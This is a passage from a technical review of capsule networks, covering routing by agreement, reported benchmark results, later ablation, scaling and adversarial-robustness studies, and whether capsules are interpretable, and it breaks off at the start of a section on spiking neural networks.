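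The version for MNIST digits begins with an ordinary convolutional layer of 256 filters. A second convolutional layer produces the primary capsules, which come in 32 types at each of 36 positions, or 1,152 in total. Each capsule outputs a vector u_i of eight numbers. The next layer has ten digit capsules, one for each class, which output vectors of 16 numbers.

Every primary capsule i makes a prediction, or vote, for the vector of every digit capsule j:

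û_ij = W_ij u_i.

Backpropagation learns the vote matrices W_ij. There are 11,520 of them, each with 128 weights. A digit capsule adds up the votes it receives,

s_j = Σ_i c_ij û_ij,

where c_ij is the share of capsule i's output that goes to digit j. The ten shares of each primary capsule add up to one. The squashing function then sets the length of the total without changing its direction:

v_j = (|s_j|² / (1 + |s_j|²)) × (s_j / |s_j|).

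A total of length 1/3 gives an output of length 0.1, a total of length 1 gives 0.5, and a total of length 3 gives 0.9. The output is always shorter than 1, so its length can represent a probability.

The network computes the shares afresh for every image, using a procedure called routing by agreement. Each pairing of a primary capsule i with a digit capsule j has a score b_ij, which starts at zero. In every round, the network applies the softmax function to each primary capsule's ten scores to get its shares, computes the digit vectors, and adds the dot product û_ij·v_j to each score. This product is large when capsule i's vote for digit j points the same way as digit j's vector, which combines the votes of all the primary capsules. Sabour and colleagues used three rounds.

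Suppose a capsule has two possible parents, and its agreement stays constant at 0.8 with the first and 0.1 with the second. Both scores start at zero, so the first parent's share is 0.50. After one update the scores are 0.8 and 0.1, and the first parent's share rises to 0.67. After a second update they are 1.6 and 0.2, and its share rises to 0.80. In the real network the agreements also change, because a parent's vector turns towards a capsule's vote as the parent receives more of it, which usually increases their agreement further.

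The procedure resembles a transformer's attention in reverse, because a capsule divides up what it sends out rather than what it takes in.

Training uses a margin loss, which compares the length of each digit vector with a target. For digit k the loss is

L_k = T_k max(0, 0.9 − |v_k|)² + 0.5 (1 − T_k) max(0, |v_k| − 0.1)²,

where T_k is 1 if the digit is in the image and 0 if it isn't. A digit that is present costs nothing once its vector is at least 0.9 long, and an absent one costs nothing if its vector is no longer than 0.1. Adding up ten separate losses allows an image to contain several digits.

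A second, smaller loss comes from a reconstruction network with three ordinary layers. During training, this network receives only the correct digit's 16-number vector and learns to redraw the image from it. The procedure multiplies the squared pixel error by 0.0005 and adds the result to the margin loss. This trains the digit capsule to encode how someone wrote the digit as well as which digit it is.

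### What a person could read from it

In an ordinary network, the designer does not choose what a single hidden unit's output means. Sabour and colleagues gave a capsule's output vector two meanings. Its length represents the presence of an entity, and its direction represents the entity's pose and other properties. The routing shares supply the parse tree, since a large share from capsule i to capsule j means the network has assigned part i to whole j. The network would then be decomposable in Lipton's sense, and an explanation of a decision could list the parts the network found, show that their votes agreed, and follow the shares from the chosen digit back to its parts.

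Training enforces only some of these meanings. The margin loss ties the length of each of the ten digit capsules' vectors to whether that digit is present, but the 1,152 primary capsules have no labels. Someone who traced a large share back to a primary capsule would still have to work out what that capsule had detected. The reconstruction loss requires the digit vector as a whole to describe the digit, but it doesn't assign any property to a particular number in the vector.

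The tree also has only two levels, because routing takes place between just one pair of layers. It is only an approximate tree, because each capsule spreads its output over all ten digits, whereas a part in a true tree has one parent. If a capsule had a constant agreement of 0.8 with one digit and 0.1 with each of the other nine, the favoured digit's share over three rounds would be 0.10, 0.18 and 0.31. Stronger agreement with that digit would increase its share, so how closely the shares resemble a tree depends on what the network learns.

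### The original results

Sabour and colleagues compared their network with a convolutional one on MNIST and on MultiMNIST, a harder set made by laying one digit over another. The digits' bounding boxes overlapped by 80% on average. They also tested their network with different numbers of routing rounds and without the reconstruction loss. With a single round, every share stays at one tenth, so agreement has no effect.

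| Network | Routing rounds | Reconstruction loss | MNIST error | MultiMNIST error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | – | – | 0.39% | 8.1% |
| Capsule | 1 | No | 0.34% | – |
| Capsule | 1 | Yes | 0.29% | 7.5% |
| Capsule | 3 | No | 0.35% | – |
| Capsule | 3 | Yes | 0.25% | 5.2% |

The best capsule network made about 25 errors on the 10,000 MNIST test images, against 39 for a convolutional network with more than four times as many parameters. Routing accounted for only part of this improvement. Without the reconstruction loss, going from one round of routing to three made no real difference, and the convolutional network was trained without that loss. The extra rounds helped far more on overlapping digits, cutting the error from 7.5% to 5.2%. Routing should help with this task because the network has to match strokes to digits. In the examples Sabour and colleagues published, the network's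 separate drawings of the two digits mostly matched the originals, even where the strokes crossed. It could not draw a 7 from an image containing only a 5 and a 0.

"Dynamic Routing Between Capsules" (2017) tested how well a capsule network and a convolutional network handled changes in viewpoint. The researchers trained both on digits that had only been shifted, then tested them on affNIST, in which the digits are also slightly rotated, stretched or slanted. They stopped training the capsule network early so that its accuracy on shifted digits (99.23%) was close to the convolutional network's (99.22%). On affNIST, the capsule network scored 79% and the convolutional network 66%. The comparison is reasonably well matched because the networks were also similar in size, but 79% is still a large drop for a design meant to handle such changes.

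The result most relevant to interpretability came from altering the digit vectors. Sabour and colleagues changed one of a vector's 16 numbers in steps of 0.05, from 0.25 below its value to 0.25 above, and had the reconstruction network redraw the digit each time. Some numbers affected stroke thickness or the slant of part of the digit, and one almost always affected its width. Others affected a single feature, such as the loop of a 6, and several affected two properties together, such as size and thickness.

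This is close to a causal test, but the effect was on the drawing, which the network does not use to classify the image. It classifies by comparing the lengths of the ten vectors. The experiment therefore shows what information a digit capsule holds, but not whether slant or thickness affected the decision.

Results on photographs were weaker. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, an ensemble of seven capsule networks had an error of 10.6%, about the same as the first convolutional networks applied to it. Sabour and colleagues partly blamed the varied backgrounds, since a capsule network tends to account for everything in an image. *Capsule Network Performance on Complex Data* (Xi, Bing and Jin, 2017) described an early attempt to improve on this with limited computing power, which reached only 71.5% accuracy (28.5% error).

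### Matrix capsules and EM routing

In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) replaced much of this design. They objected that using a vector's length as a probability required an "unprincipled" squashing function, and that the old measure of agreement barely distinguished good matches from very good ones. They gave each capsule a separate number a_i for presence and a 4×4 matrix M_i for pose. Computing a vote by multiplying the pose by another 4×4 matrix also takes only 16 weights, compared with 256 for turning one vector of 16 numbers into another.

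The new routing procedure treats votes as points and looks for clusters. It is a version of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical method that alternates between two steps:

1. Each higher capsule j takes the votes V_ij = M_i W_ij currently assigned to it and calculates their weighted mean, which becomes its pose, and their spread σ_h in each of the 16 dimensions h.
2. Each lower capsule reassigns its vote, favouring active higher capsules whose clusters lie close to it.

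A higher capsule becomes active when many votes form a tight cluster. Its activation is

a_j = logistic(λ(β_a − Σ_h (β_u + log σ_h) R_j)),

where R_j is the total weight of the votes assigned to it, training sets β_a and β_u, and λ rises on a fixed schedule. The logistic function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A small spread makes log σ_h strongly negative, which raises the activation, and more votes increase the effect. "Present" now has a fairly exact meaning, namely that the parts agree about the pose of the whole. As before, nobody tells the network which object or part a hidden capsule should represent.

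Hinton, Sabour and Frosst tested the network on smallNORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories, taken from many angles. Its error was 1.8%, or 1.4% after averaging over several crops of each image, compared with 2.56% for the best earlier result. Their own convolutional baseline had an error of 5.2%, despite extensive tuning and about 13 times as many parameters. Using one routing round instead of three raised the capsule network's error to 9.7%. Replacing its training loss with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, raised the error to 5.8%, slightly worse than the baseline.

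"Matrix Capsules with EM Routing" (2018) tested a capsule network and a convolutional baseline on new viewpoints. Both were trained on a third of the camera directions, and the capsule network's training was stopped once it matched the baseline's 3.7% error on those directions. On unfamiliar directions, the capsule network's error was 13.5% and the baseline's was 20%. In a similar test with unfamiliar camera heights, the errors were 12.3% and 17.8%. These are the clearest results in favour of the original argument about viewpoint.

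The same paper made the first claim about adversarial examples. One attack changed every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increased the network's error, and another repeated this in smaller steps. Both used the gradients of the network under attack, and both harmed the capsule network much less than the convolutional one. Hinton and his colleagues also checked for one form of gradient masking. The capsule network had fewer zero gradients than the convolutional network. Its gradients were about 100 times smaller, compared with 10¹⁶ times smaller in a known case of false robustness.

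They then created adversarial images using one convolutional network and tried them on the capsule network and a second convolutional network. The capsule network did not do noticeably better than the second convolutional network. If capsules relied on features that are harder to disturb, they should have had some advantage here too, so some gradient masking may have remained. Neither of the direct attacks took the routing procedure into account, and attacks built for capsules, such as Gu's, came later.

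### Who claimed that capsules were explainable

The papers of 2011, 2017 and 2018 present capsules as a way to recognise objects from new angles, separate overlapping objects and use fewer parameters. None presents interpretability as an advantage. The closest any comes is a caption in the 2017 paper, which offers two reconstructions as an explanation of why the network confused a 5 with a 3. When someone asked Hinton in 2014 about making machine learning more interpretable, he said that understanding large trained networks would be rather like understanding the brain, except that researchers know the wiring and can intervene freely. He did not mention capsules in that answer, though he discussed them elsewhere in the session.

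Hinton told a Toronto conference in 2017 that capsules were a "much more robust way to detect objects", according to the University of Toronto's *How U of T's 'godfather' of deep learning is reimagining AI*. He added that "you shouldn't believe it" until the method worked on large datasets. The press mostly focused on the claim about viewpoint. A New York Times story, which Business Standard (2017) reprinted, described the aim as recognising a coffee cup from any angle after seeing it from only one. In the published experiments, capsule networks were trained on many angles and still made many more errors on new ones. O'Reilly's *Introducing capsule networks* told programmers that the design gives them "the hierarchy of parts for free".

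Other researchers made the explicit claim of explainability. In *Improved Explainability of Capsule Networks*, Shahroudnejad, Mohammadi and Plataniotis (2018) argued that capsules have "intrinsic explainability" because routing builds what they called a relevance path from the parts to the answer, so no post-hoc method is needed. Their example was a network that finds eyes, a nose and a mouth but reports no face. The capsule lengths would show that the parts were present, and the conflicting votes would show why the network did not report a face.

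Shahroudnejad and colleagues experimented only on MNIST, with two numbers in each digit capsule instead of 16. Changing either number altered both the thickness and the shape of a digit, so neither stood for a single property. On 1,000 test images, the correct digit had the second-longest vector in all but one of the errors, and they proposed showing users these runners-up as an explanation. An ordinary classifier can also rank its classes, but they did not compare the capsule network with one. They also did not trace a relevance path for any image.

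They also describe the shares as adding up to one over the primary capsules that feed a digit, but in the 2017 algorithm the shares add up to one over the digits that a primary capsule can feed. A capsule that has detected nothing useful must still divide its whole output among the digits. A large share shows which digit a capsule is routed mainly to, but the capsule's contribution also depends on the size of its vote, so the shares alone do not identify the parts that mattered.

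The claim spread despite this thin evidence. In May 2018 a student presented the EM-routing paper in a seminar on explainable machine learning (Lüth, 2018, *Matrix Capsules with EM routing*). A doctoral thesis from the University of Turin, *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (Renzulli, 2024), later described capsule representations as "more robust, pose-aware, and interpretable", listing interpretability beside the properties that Hinton and his colleagues had actually tested.

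## Capsule networks under later tests (2018–2026)

The early experiments compared capsule networks with only a few convolutional ones and gave little evidence about the tree that routing is supposed to build. Most of the original advantages did not hold up when other teams repeated the comparisons with stronger baselines, removed components one at a time, measured the tree and designed attacks around the network's votes.

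### A stronger baseline

Sabour and colleagues' main evidence that their capsule network handled changes in viewpoint better than a convolutional network was its higher accuracy on the distorted digits of affNIST. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) objected that the convolutional network was a weak baseline. It ended in fully connected layers, which have separate weights for every position in the image. Image classifiers commonly use global average pooling instead, averaging each filter's output over the whole image.

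Gu, Tresp and Hu built a network from the capsule network's two convolutional layers, global average pooling and a single output layer. They trained it only on shifted digits and stopped training early, as in the 2017 experiment.

| Network | Parameters | affNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional baseline from 2017 | 35.4 million | 66% |
| Capsule network from 2017 | 13.5 million | 79% |
| The same without routing | 13.5 million | 81.8% |
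| Without routing and with one shared vote matrix | 7.5 million | 93.2% |
| Convolutional, with global average pooling | 5.3 million | 94.1% |

(Sabour and colleagues had described the first two networks as similar in size, which does not match these counts.)

Hinton had called pooling a disaster because it discards positions, yet the network that pooled over the entire image did best. The strongest capsule network in the table also pools, though less obviously. If every primary capsule uses the same vote matrix W and every vote counts equally, the average of the votes Wu_i is W times the average of the capsules u_i, and averaging the capsules over all positions is global average pooling. However, the plain network's lead over the better capsule designs was small. Matrix capsules with EM routing reached 93.1% on the same test.

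Filter size explains much of the original gap. The 2017 baseline used 5×5-pixel filters, while the capsule network used 9×9. When Gu, Tresp and Hu gave both networks 5×5 filters, the capsule network's lead shrank from 13 percentage points to about four, although it was also less accurate on ordinary digits. With 3×3 filters, the capsule network fell behind, at 61% against 65%.

### What each component contributed

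The same study measured the effect of each component separately. It started from the simplified capsule network, with no routing and one shared matrix, for affNIST, and from the full capsule network for overlapping digits. Each row of the table below changes only one component.

| Component | affNIST, with | affNIST, without | Overlapping digits, with | Overlapping digits, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
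| Routing | 90.1% | 93.6% | 93.3% | 90.1% |
| Separate vote matrices | 80.5% | 93.6% | 93.3% | 86.4% |
| Squashing function | 93.6% | 80.4% | 93.3% | 87.2% |
| Reconstruction loss | 93.6% | 93.5% | 93.3% | 90.2% |
| Margin loss instead of cross-entropy | 93.6% | 94.7% | 93.3% | 91.2% |

Results on affNIST varied by about 1.5 points from run to run, so the effect of the margin loss there may be due to chance. The larger differences are less likely to be. Routing and separate vote matrices, the two components that are meant to match parts to wholes, reduced accuracy on distorted digits and improved it on overlapping ones. Gu, Tresp and Hu attribute the improvement to extra capacity. Separate matrices work like a fully connected layer, which preserves information about where each stroke is, and routing adds flexibility by weighting the votes.

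Routing therefore helped with overlapping digits, the task that suited it best, as the 2017 results had suggested, but a plain network still did better. With larger filters and smaller fully connected layers, the old convolutional baseline scored 97.11%, compared with 95.18% for a capsule network of similar size. The plain network that won on affNIST was a different one, with global average pooling. It did much worse than the capsule network on overlapping digits, because averaging over the image mixes the two digits together. Gu, Tresp and Hu acknowledge that no single convolutional network beat the capsule network at everything. A defender could reasonably call the 2017 design a better all-rounder than either rival, though capsule networks face the same trade-off, since sharing the vote matrix greatly improved the affNIST score but lowered the score on overlapping digits by seven points.

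The study also examined the most important result for interpretability, which was that changing one number in a digit's vector could alter a recognisable property of the drawing. To measure how neatly a vector separates such properties, Gu, Tresp and Hu made a series of images that differed only in one property, such as rotation, and recorded how much each of the vector's 16 numbers varied. If p_k is the fraction of the total variance that belongs to number k, the compactness score is

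Σ_k p_k log(16 p_k).

The score is zero if all 16 numbers vary equally and reaches its maximum of log 16 (about 2.8 with natural logarithms) if only one varies.

Removing routing from the capsule network raised its score for vertical shifts from 0.046 to 0.319, and raised its scores on all six properties tested by factors of roughly 5 to 24. An ordinary convolutional network trained to redraw its input scored 0.0009 for vertical shifts. Making it redraw the image from only the correct class's numbers raised the score to 0.003, and adding the squashing function raised it to 0.319. The readable digit vectors thus came from squashing and class-conditional reconstruction, which both work in an ordinary network, and routing made the vectors less readable. Even the best score was far from the maximum, so no network came close to having one number per property.

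### Whether routing matters to the answer

Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, had already tested routing in isolation. They placed a capsule layer on top of ResNet-34, a standard deep convolutional network, and compared five routing algorithms with two trivial substitutes. One gave every connection the same fixed strength, and the other drew strengths at random between 0.8 and 1.2.

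On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the 2017 routing algorithm scored 88.9% with two rounds of routing, 88.4% with three and 86.5% with ten. Replacing routing with equal strengths gave 90.9%, and random strengths gave 91.1%. EM routing also did slightly worse than both substitutes. Only one of the five routing algorithms beat them, by less than 0.2 points, which is well within the variation between runs. Routing did not help with rotated or shifted digits either.

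Paik and colleagues trained networks with routing, then replaced the routing shares with equal or random ones during testing, and accuracy barely changed. An explanation that traced a decision through its largest shares would therefore rely on values that had little effect on accuracy. In another experiment, they regrouped the neurons arbitrarily into capsules before training, and the network learned just as well. This suggests that grouping alone does not make the neurons in a capsule describe the same object.

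The 2017 algorithm also has a feedback loop. In each round, a capsule's new share for a parent is proportional to its old share multiplied by the exponential of their agreement, so a small lead in agreement keeps growing. The shares can settle only if all the remaining parents agree with the capsule equally well, which is very unlikely, or if one parent receives the whole share. Paik and colleagues always saw the second outcome when they let routing continue. Routing then gives each part a single parent, as in a tree, even when the image is ambiguous, so the result is overconfident.

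These experiments do not refute every earlier result in favour of routing. ResNet-34 may have done most of the recognition before the capsules received any input, although using a much shallower network underneath did not help. The networks scored only about 91% on the smallNORB toy photographs. The matrix capsule network of 2018 had scored far higher on them, and only with repeated routing, but Paik and colleagues did not reproduce its full architecture.

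### Looking for the parse tree

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) measured the tree itself in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, because a network could classify well without building one. They trained 121 versions of the 2017 design, 81 on digits and 40 on CIFAR-10, with one to eight routing layers. They changed the early convolutional layers and the squashing function to stack capsules.

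If routing builds a parse tree, a part should be able to belong to different wholes in different images. A wheel, for example, should go to "car" in one photograph and "bicycle" in another. Mitterreiter and colleagues compared each capsule with an ideal one that always sends its whole output to a single parent and uses all n possible parents equally often. Its share for any one parent is then 1 in a fraction 1/n of the images and 0 in the rest, so the standard deviation of that share is

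√((1/n)(1 − 1/n)).

They divided the actual standard deviation for each parent by this ideal value and added up the results. A capsule that treats every image the same way scores zero, and an ideal one scores n.

Their main example had four layers of 16 capsules and a final layer of ten, one for each digit. The average scores in the second and third layers were 1.72 and 1.79. Mitterreiter and colleagues interpret the score as the number of parents that a capsule effectively uses, but it can overstate that number. A capsule with seven working parents, about the number available to the second layer, would score 2.9 if it simply alternated between two of them. The routes in the middle of the network were therefore almost the same for every image. The final routing step scored higher, at 3.78, probably because training directly specifies what the digit capsules should represent.

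The lowest layer had a more basic problem. A capsule should be active only when its part is present, but all 16 primary capsules were active for every image. Their activity therefore could not have distinguished a digit with a loop from one without.

The other test was of viewpoint invariance. Rotating or stretching a digit should change the direction of a capsule's vector but not its length. Mitterreiter and colleagues measured each capsule's length on a set of images and on distorted copies of them, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of lengths. A viewpoint-invariant tree would give a correlation of one. The correlation fell steadily as the distortion increased, both in every intermediate layer and in the primary capsules of the original 2017 network. This is the most damaging result for the original theory, because a stable length and a changing pose were the reasons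 for using capsules.

### Why dead capsules stay dead

Many capsules in the deeper networks were dead, which Mitterreiter and colleagues define as having a length that stays close to zero for all images. In the main example, 7% of capsules were dead in the second layer, 56% in the third and 63% in the fourth. The proportion reached 84% in some layers of the networks trained on CIFAR-10, and 29 of 32 capsules were dead in one layer of a digit network. The main example had only about six working capsules in its fourth layer, too few to give each of the ten digits its own branch.

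A capsule's vote is the product of its output u_i and a vote matrix W_ij. By the chain rule, each factor's gradient depends on the size of the other, and this can trap a capsule:

1. The capsule's output shrinks towards zero, and its votes shrink too.
2. The gradient for each vote matrix is proportional to the capsule's output, so the matrices almost stop changing.
3. The error signal has to pass back through those matrices to reach the capsule. If they are also small, hardly any of it arrives.
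4. Without that signal, the weights leading into the capsule do not change either, and its output stays near zero.

Suppose the output and the matrix are single numbers, u and w, and the error signal at the vote is 1. The gradient for w is then u, and the gradient for u is w. Both gradients are 1 when u and w are 1, but only 0.01 when u and w are 0.01. If u and w are both exactly zero, neither can change. Mitterreiter and colleagues tracked the capsules and their gradients during training and found that dead capsules never became active again.

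Capsules in the top layer avoid dying because the margin loss acts directly on their lengths. The 2017 network had only one routing step, so it had no unsupervised middle layer where capsules could die. Dying capsules become a problem in the deeper hierarchy that the theory calls for.

The argument explains why a capsule stays dead but not why it starts to decline. For that, Mitterreiter and colleagues point to the direction in which routing divides its shares. Each lower capsule splits a fixed total among the higher capsules, so they compete and some may receive almost nothing. A transformer's attention, by contrast, guarantees every piece some input.

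### Depth and size

Earlier experiments had shown that stacking capsule layers was difficult. When Xi and colleagues added one more capsule layer to the 2017 network, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 25 passes through the training data was 10.1%, about the same as guessing among ten categories, compared with 67.5% without the extra layer. *Adaptive Routing Between Capsules* (2019) attributed the difficulty to vanishing gradients, meaning that the training signal fades as it passes back through the layers, and proposed a different routing rule. Paik and colleagues tried two to five capsule layers and saw no improvement. Mitterreiter and colleagues' best networks on CIFAR-10 scored 79% with two routing layers, 69% with four and 43% with six.

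Mitterreiter and colleagues report that on digits, replacing routing by agreement with equal shares improved all 21 of the leading architectures they list, by three to eight points. On CIFAR-10, routing matched or beat equal shares in all 21 architectures listed, although they write that equal shares did better there too. Three of the deeper networks with equal shares scored 21% or less on CIFAR-10. Routing is therefore not always harmful, and its effect seems to depend on the data and the rest of the network.

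The original capsule design also scales poorly because every primary capsule needs its own matrix for every class. Its routing layer has about 1.5 million weights for MNIST, but Mitterreiter and colleagues calculate that it would need 44 billion for ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Other capsule designs avoid this growth, but the best ImageNet result the researchers knew of for any capsule network was 60.07%, from a 2019 variant with a different kind of routing. The best transformer-based system at the time scored 90.88% and the best convolutional network 90.02%. Capsule networks were therefore far from competitive on large problems, although the gap does not isolate the effect of capsules because the systems were not matched for size or training data.

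### Attacks that use gradients and attacks that don't

The 2018 paper on matrix capsules reported better resistance to adversarial examples. Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019) tested the claim in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, using four attacks on four data sets. They compared capsule and convolutional networks matched closely for accuracy (88.21% and 88.22% on CIFAR-10, for example) and measured how much an attack had to alter an image to fool each one. The table gives the average size of the change for two of the attacks. A larger number means a more robust network.

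| Data set | DeepFool, convolutional | DeepFool, capsule | Boundary attack, convolutional | Boundary attack, capsule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.07 | 2.02 | 3.07 | 3.26 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 0.31 | 0.55 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.41 | 0.80 | 2.42 | 1.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 1.38 | 0.72 |

DeepFool follows the network's gradients. The boundary attack uses only the network's answers, starting from a heavily altered image that the network already gets wrong and moving it closer to the original by trial and error. On images of clothes and house numbers, capsule networks looked almost twice as robust as convolutional ones against DeepFool but were weaker against the boundary attack. Gradient masking would produce this pattern, but the pattern is not proof of it, because Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is also gradient-based, needed slightly smaller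 changes to fool the capsule networks than the convolutional ones on those data sets. Michels and colleagues concluded that sufficiently sophisticated attacks fool both kinds of network equally easily. This is a fair summary overall, but the capsule network was harder to fool on MNIST under all four attacks.

### Detecting attacks by redrawing the image

Hinton's group also tried to detect adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly. In *DARCCC* (2018), Frosst, Sabour and Hinton had a capsule network redraw each image from the vector of the winning class. If the network classifies an altered 4 as a 9, the redrawn image should look like a 9 and differ noticeably from the input. The system flags any image that differs from its redrawn version by more than a set threshold. The method also worked quite well for convolutional networks that had learned to redraw their inputs.

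Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) tested this more thoroughly in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, setting the threshold to wrongly flag 5% of normal images. They compared a capsule network with two convolutional networks of the same size, one that redrew the image from the winning class's neurons and one that redrew it from its whole last hidden layer. On MNIST, a standard gradient attack changed the capsule network's answer for 99% of images, but the system detected all of them.

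They then designed an attack on their own defence. The attack alternates between changing the image to produce a wrong answer and changing it so that the redrawn image matches it. The figures below are the percentages of images for which the attack both produced a wrong answer and escaped detection.

| Data set | Capsule | Convolutional, redrawing from the winning class | Convolutional, redrawing from the whole layer |
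|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 37.9% | 87.7% | 70.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 75.5% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| SVHN | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The capsule network did best on all three data sets, but its advantage almost disappeared on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Its lead on SVHN was larger when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong answer, with 79.2% of attacks going undetected, compared with 97.9% and 99.3% for the other two networks.

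Qin and colleagues also looked at the images that escaped detection. Many that fooled the capsule network resembled the class the attacker had chosen, so a person might have made the same mistake. The attack also succeeded more often between similar classes, such as a shirt and a T-shirt. This did not happen with the convolutional networks, and Qin and colleagues took this difference as evidence that capsules use features closer to the ones people use. It is the best evidence for that idea, but it comes from small, simple images. Qin and colleagues acknowledged that comparing pixels is a poor measure of similarity for complex photographs, and that it makes little sense to redraw a whole scene from the vector of one object.

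### The vote attack

In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) attacked capsule networks through their votes. They suspected that repeated routing obscured the gradients, so their attack skips routing. Because each vote already refers to a particular class, an attacker can average the votes for each class, apply the squashing function and follow the gradients of the result. The full network, including routing, then classifies the altered image.

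On CIFAR-10, the capsule network and a comparable ResNet both had an accuracy of about 92% on normal images. A standard attack that made repeated small steps along the gradient reduced the ResNet to 0% and the capsule network to 17.3%. The same procedure reduced the capsule network to 4.83% when it targeted the network's votes. On images of house numbers, the standard attack reduced the ResNet to 0.06% and the capsule network to 34.8%, while the vote attack reduced the capsule network to 8.1%. Most of the capsule network's apparent robustness thus came from testing it with an attack that didn't target its votes.

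The capsule network's remaining accuracy was still higher than the ResNet's, but Gu, Wu and Tresp declined to call capsules more robust because the capsule network had more parameters and they expected a stronger attack to reduce its accuracy further. They also tried adversarial training, a standard defence that adds altered images to the training set. With this training, the ResNet's accuracy under attack was 43.9% on CIFAR-10, and the capsule network's was 43.7%. On images of house numbers, the ResNet scored 36.1% and the capsule network 30.4%.

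The vote attack also weakened detection by redrawing. On Fashion-MNIST, combining it with the attack on the redrawn image raised the undetected proportion for the capsule network from 78.2% to 86.1%, above the 81.2% for the convolutional network that redrew from the winning class. *An Evasion Attack against Stacked Capsule Autoencoder* (2020) describes how to fool a later capsule design by finding the object capsules associated with the correct category and altering the image until their output indicates that the object is absent.

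The most favourable later study is *RobCaps* (2023), by Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues. It tested DeepCaps, a deeper capsule network, against a convolutional network of the same depth and a smaller but deeper ResNet. Under a gradient attack that could change each pixel only very slightly, DeepCaps had 37.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the ResNet had 1.4%. DeepCaps also did better on traffic signs, at 50.4% against 19.0%, but the ResNet did better on MNIST, at 86.8% against 1.2%. Results on rotated, shifted and resized images were also mixed. DeepCaps beat the convolutional network of the same depth on all three data sets, but beat the ResNet only on CIFAR-10, by 78.7% to 75.8%.

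Marchisio and colleagues did not use the vote attack, so their results can't show how much of the robustness would survive it. When they tested DeepCaps without repeated routing, it handled the distorted images slightly better, and the Carlini–Wagner attack had to make larger changes to fool it, but it was weaker under the gradient attack on CIFAR-10. They concluded that routing contributes little to robustness and that the benefit comes from the capsules themselves. If DeepCaps is in fact more robust, routing by agreement is probably not the reason.

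### One implementation or the whole idea

Gu was the first author of both the ablation study and the vote attack, but three other teams, Paik's, Mitterreiter's and Marchisio's, also found that removing routing often did no harm. A better defence of capsules is that most of these tests concerned the 2017 network and its close relatives, as Mitterreiter and colleagues concede. They say that an exhaustive test is difficult because capsules have no formal definition, though they expect other designs with the same kind of softmax routing to have similar problems. The lack of a definition makes the idea hard to refute, but it also means that a success for one design is not automatically evidence for the others.

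Hinton (2021) proposed GLOM, a design without routing, in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*. It addresses the problem that every image has a different parse tree, while a network's neurons and connections are fixed. The 2017 network had a capsule for every possible node. GLOM instead gives each location in the image a vector for every level of the hierarchy. Locations that belong to the same part or object at a given level should have the same vector at that level. In a picture of a face, all the locations on the nose would share one vector at the level of parts, and the locations on the nose and mouth would share another at the level of whole objects. A person could then recover the tree by looking for groups of matching vectors, though this would not reveal what each vector means.

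The 2021 paper described an idea rather than a working system. *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (2022) built a small version and tested it on recognising objects made of ellipses. *Modern GLOM* (2026) still lists basic difficulties with encoding a hierarchy inside a network. Each part has to learn which whole it belongs to, and the vectors for different wholes tend to become identical in the higher layers, which erases the distinctions the hierarchy needs. The paper proposes encoding the hierarchy outside the network. None of this shows that a large GLOM would fail, but five years after the original proposal, researchers were still discussing how to assign parts to wholes.

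Capsules have reliably matched named features when people supplied the names. In *Encoding Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses*, LaLonde, Torigian and Bagci (2019) trained capsules on radiologists' descriptions of visible features in more than 1,000 CT scans from lung cancer screening. Their network, X-Caps, uses only these capsules to predict whether a growth is malignant. Its routing lets each capsule send its output to several parent capsules independently, rather than dividing a fixed total among them. Although X-Caps worked on two-dimensional images, it predicted malignancy almost as well as three-dimensional convolutional networks that provide no explanation.

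Later medical designs followed the same approach. *ParseCaps* (2024) has a set of concept capsules and replaces the original routing with forms of attention. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) examines Proto-Caps, which assigns each capsule to a predefined attribute and stores typical examples of it. A doctor can see the attribute scores and similar earlier cases. Proto-Caps had a reported accuracy of 93% for the diagnosis and an average of 92% for the attributes, so readable parts did not require poor performance.

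These networks are concept bottleneck models built from capsules, with each capsule named after the label it is trained to predict. Like other concept bottleneck models, they can leak information, because a capsule's vector contains several numbers and can still carry other information about the diagnosis after being trained to predict an attribute. Proto-Caps makes its diagnosis from the stored vectors that best match each capsule, not from the attribute scores a doctor sees. The causal test would be to change one attribute's vector and see whether the diagnosis changes. Comparing these networks with an ordinary network whose neurons had been grouped and trained on the same labels would show whether the capsules add anything.

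## Spiking networks and claims of natural robustness (2017–2026)

Capsule networks seemed hard to fool until attackers targeted their votes, and claims about the robustness of spiking networks ran into much the same problem. Spiking networks imitate the brain at a lower level than capsule networks, by copying how a single neuron behaves. Their neurons send all-or-nothing pulses, called spikes, so an attacker has no true gradient to follow. An attack that fails for this reason is weak evidence that the network is robust, and many such attacks succeeded once researchers found a better substitute for the gradient. The missing gradient also makes it harder to explain what a spiking network does. Much of the engineering interest in these networks comes from their low energy use on specialised chips rather than from transparency or robustness.

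### How a spiking neuron works

The usual model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It keeps a running total called the membrane potential, named after the voltage across a biological neuron's membrane. At every time step the neuron loses part of this total, adds its new input and fires if the result reaches a threshold. Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking the Spike*, write the potential as

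V[t] = α V[t−1] + Σ_i w_i S_i[t] − ϑ O[t−1].

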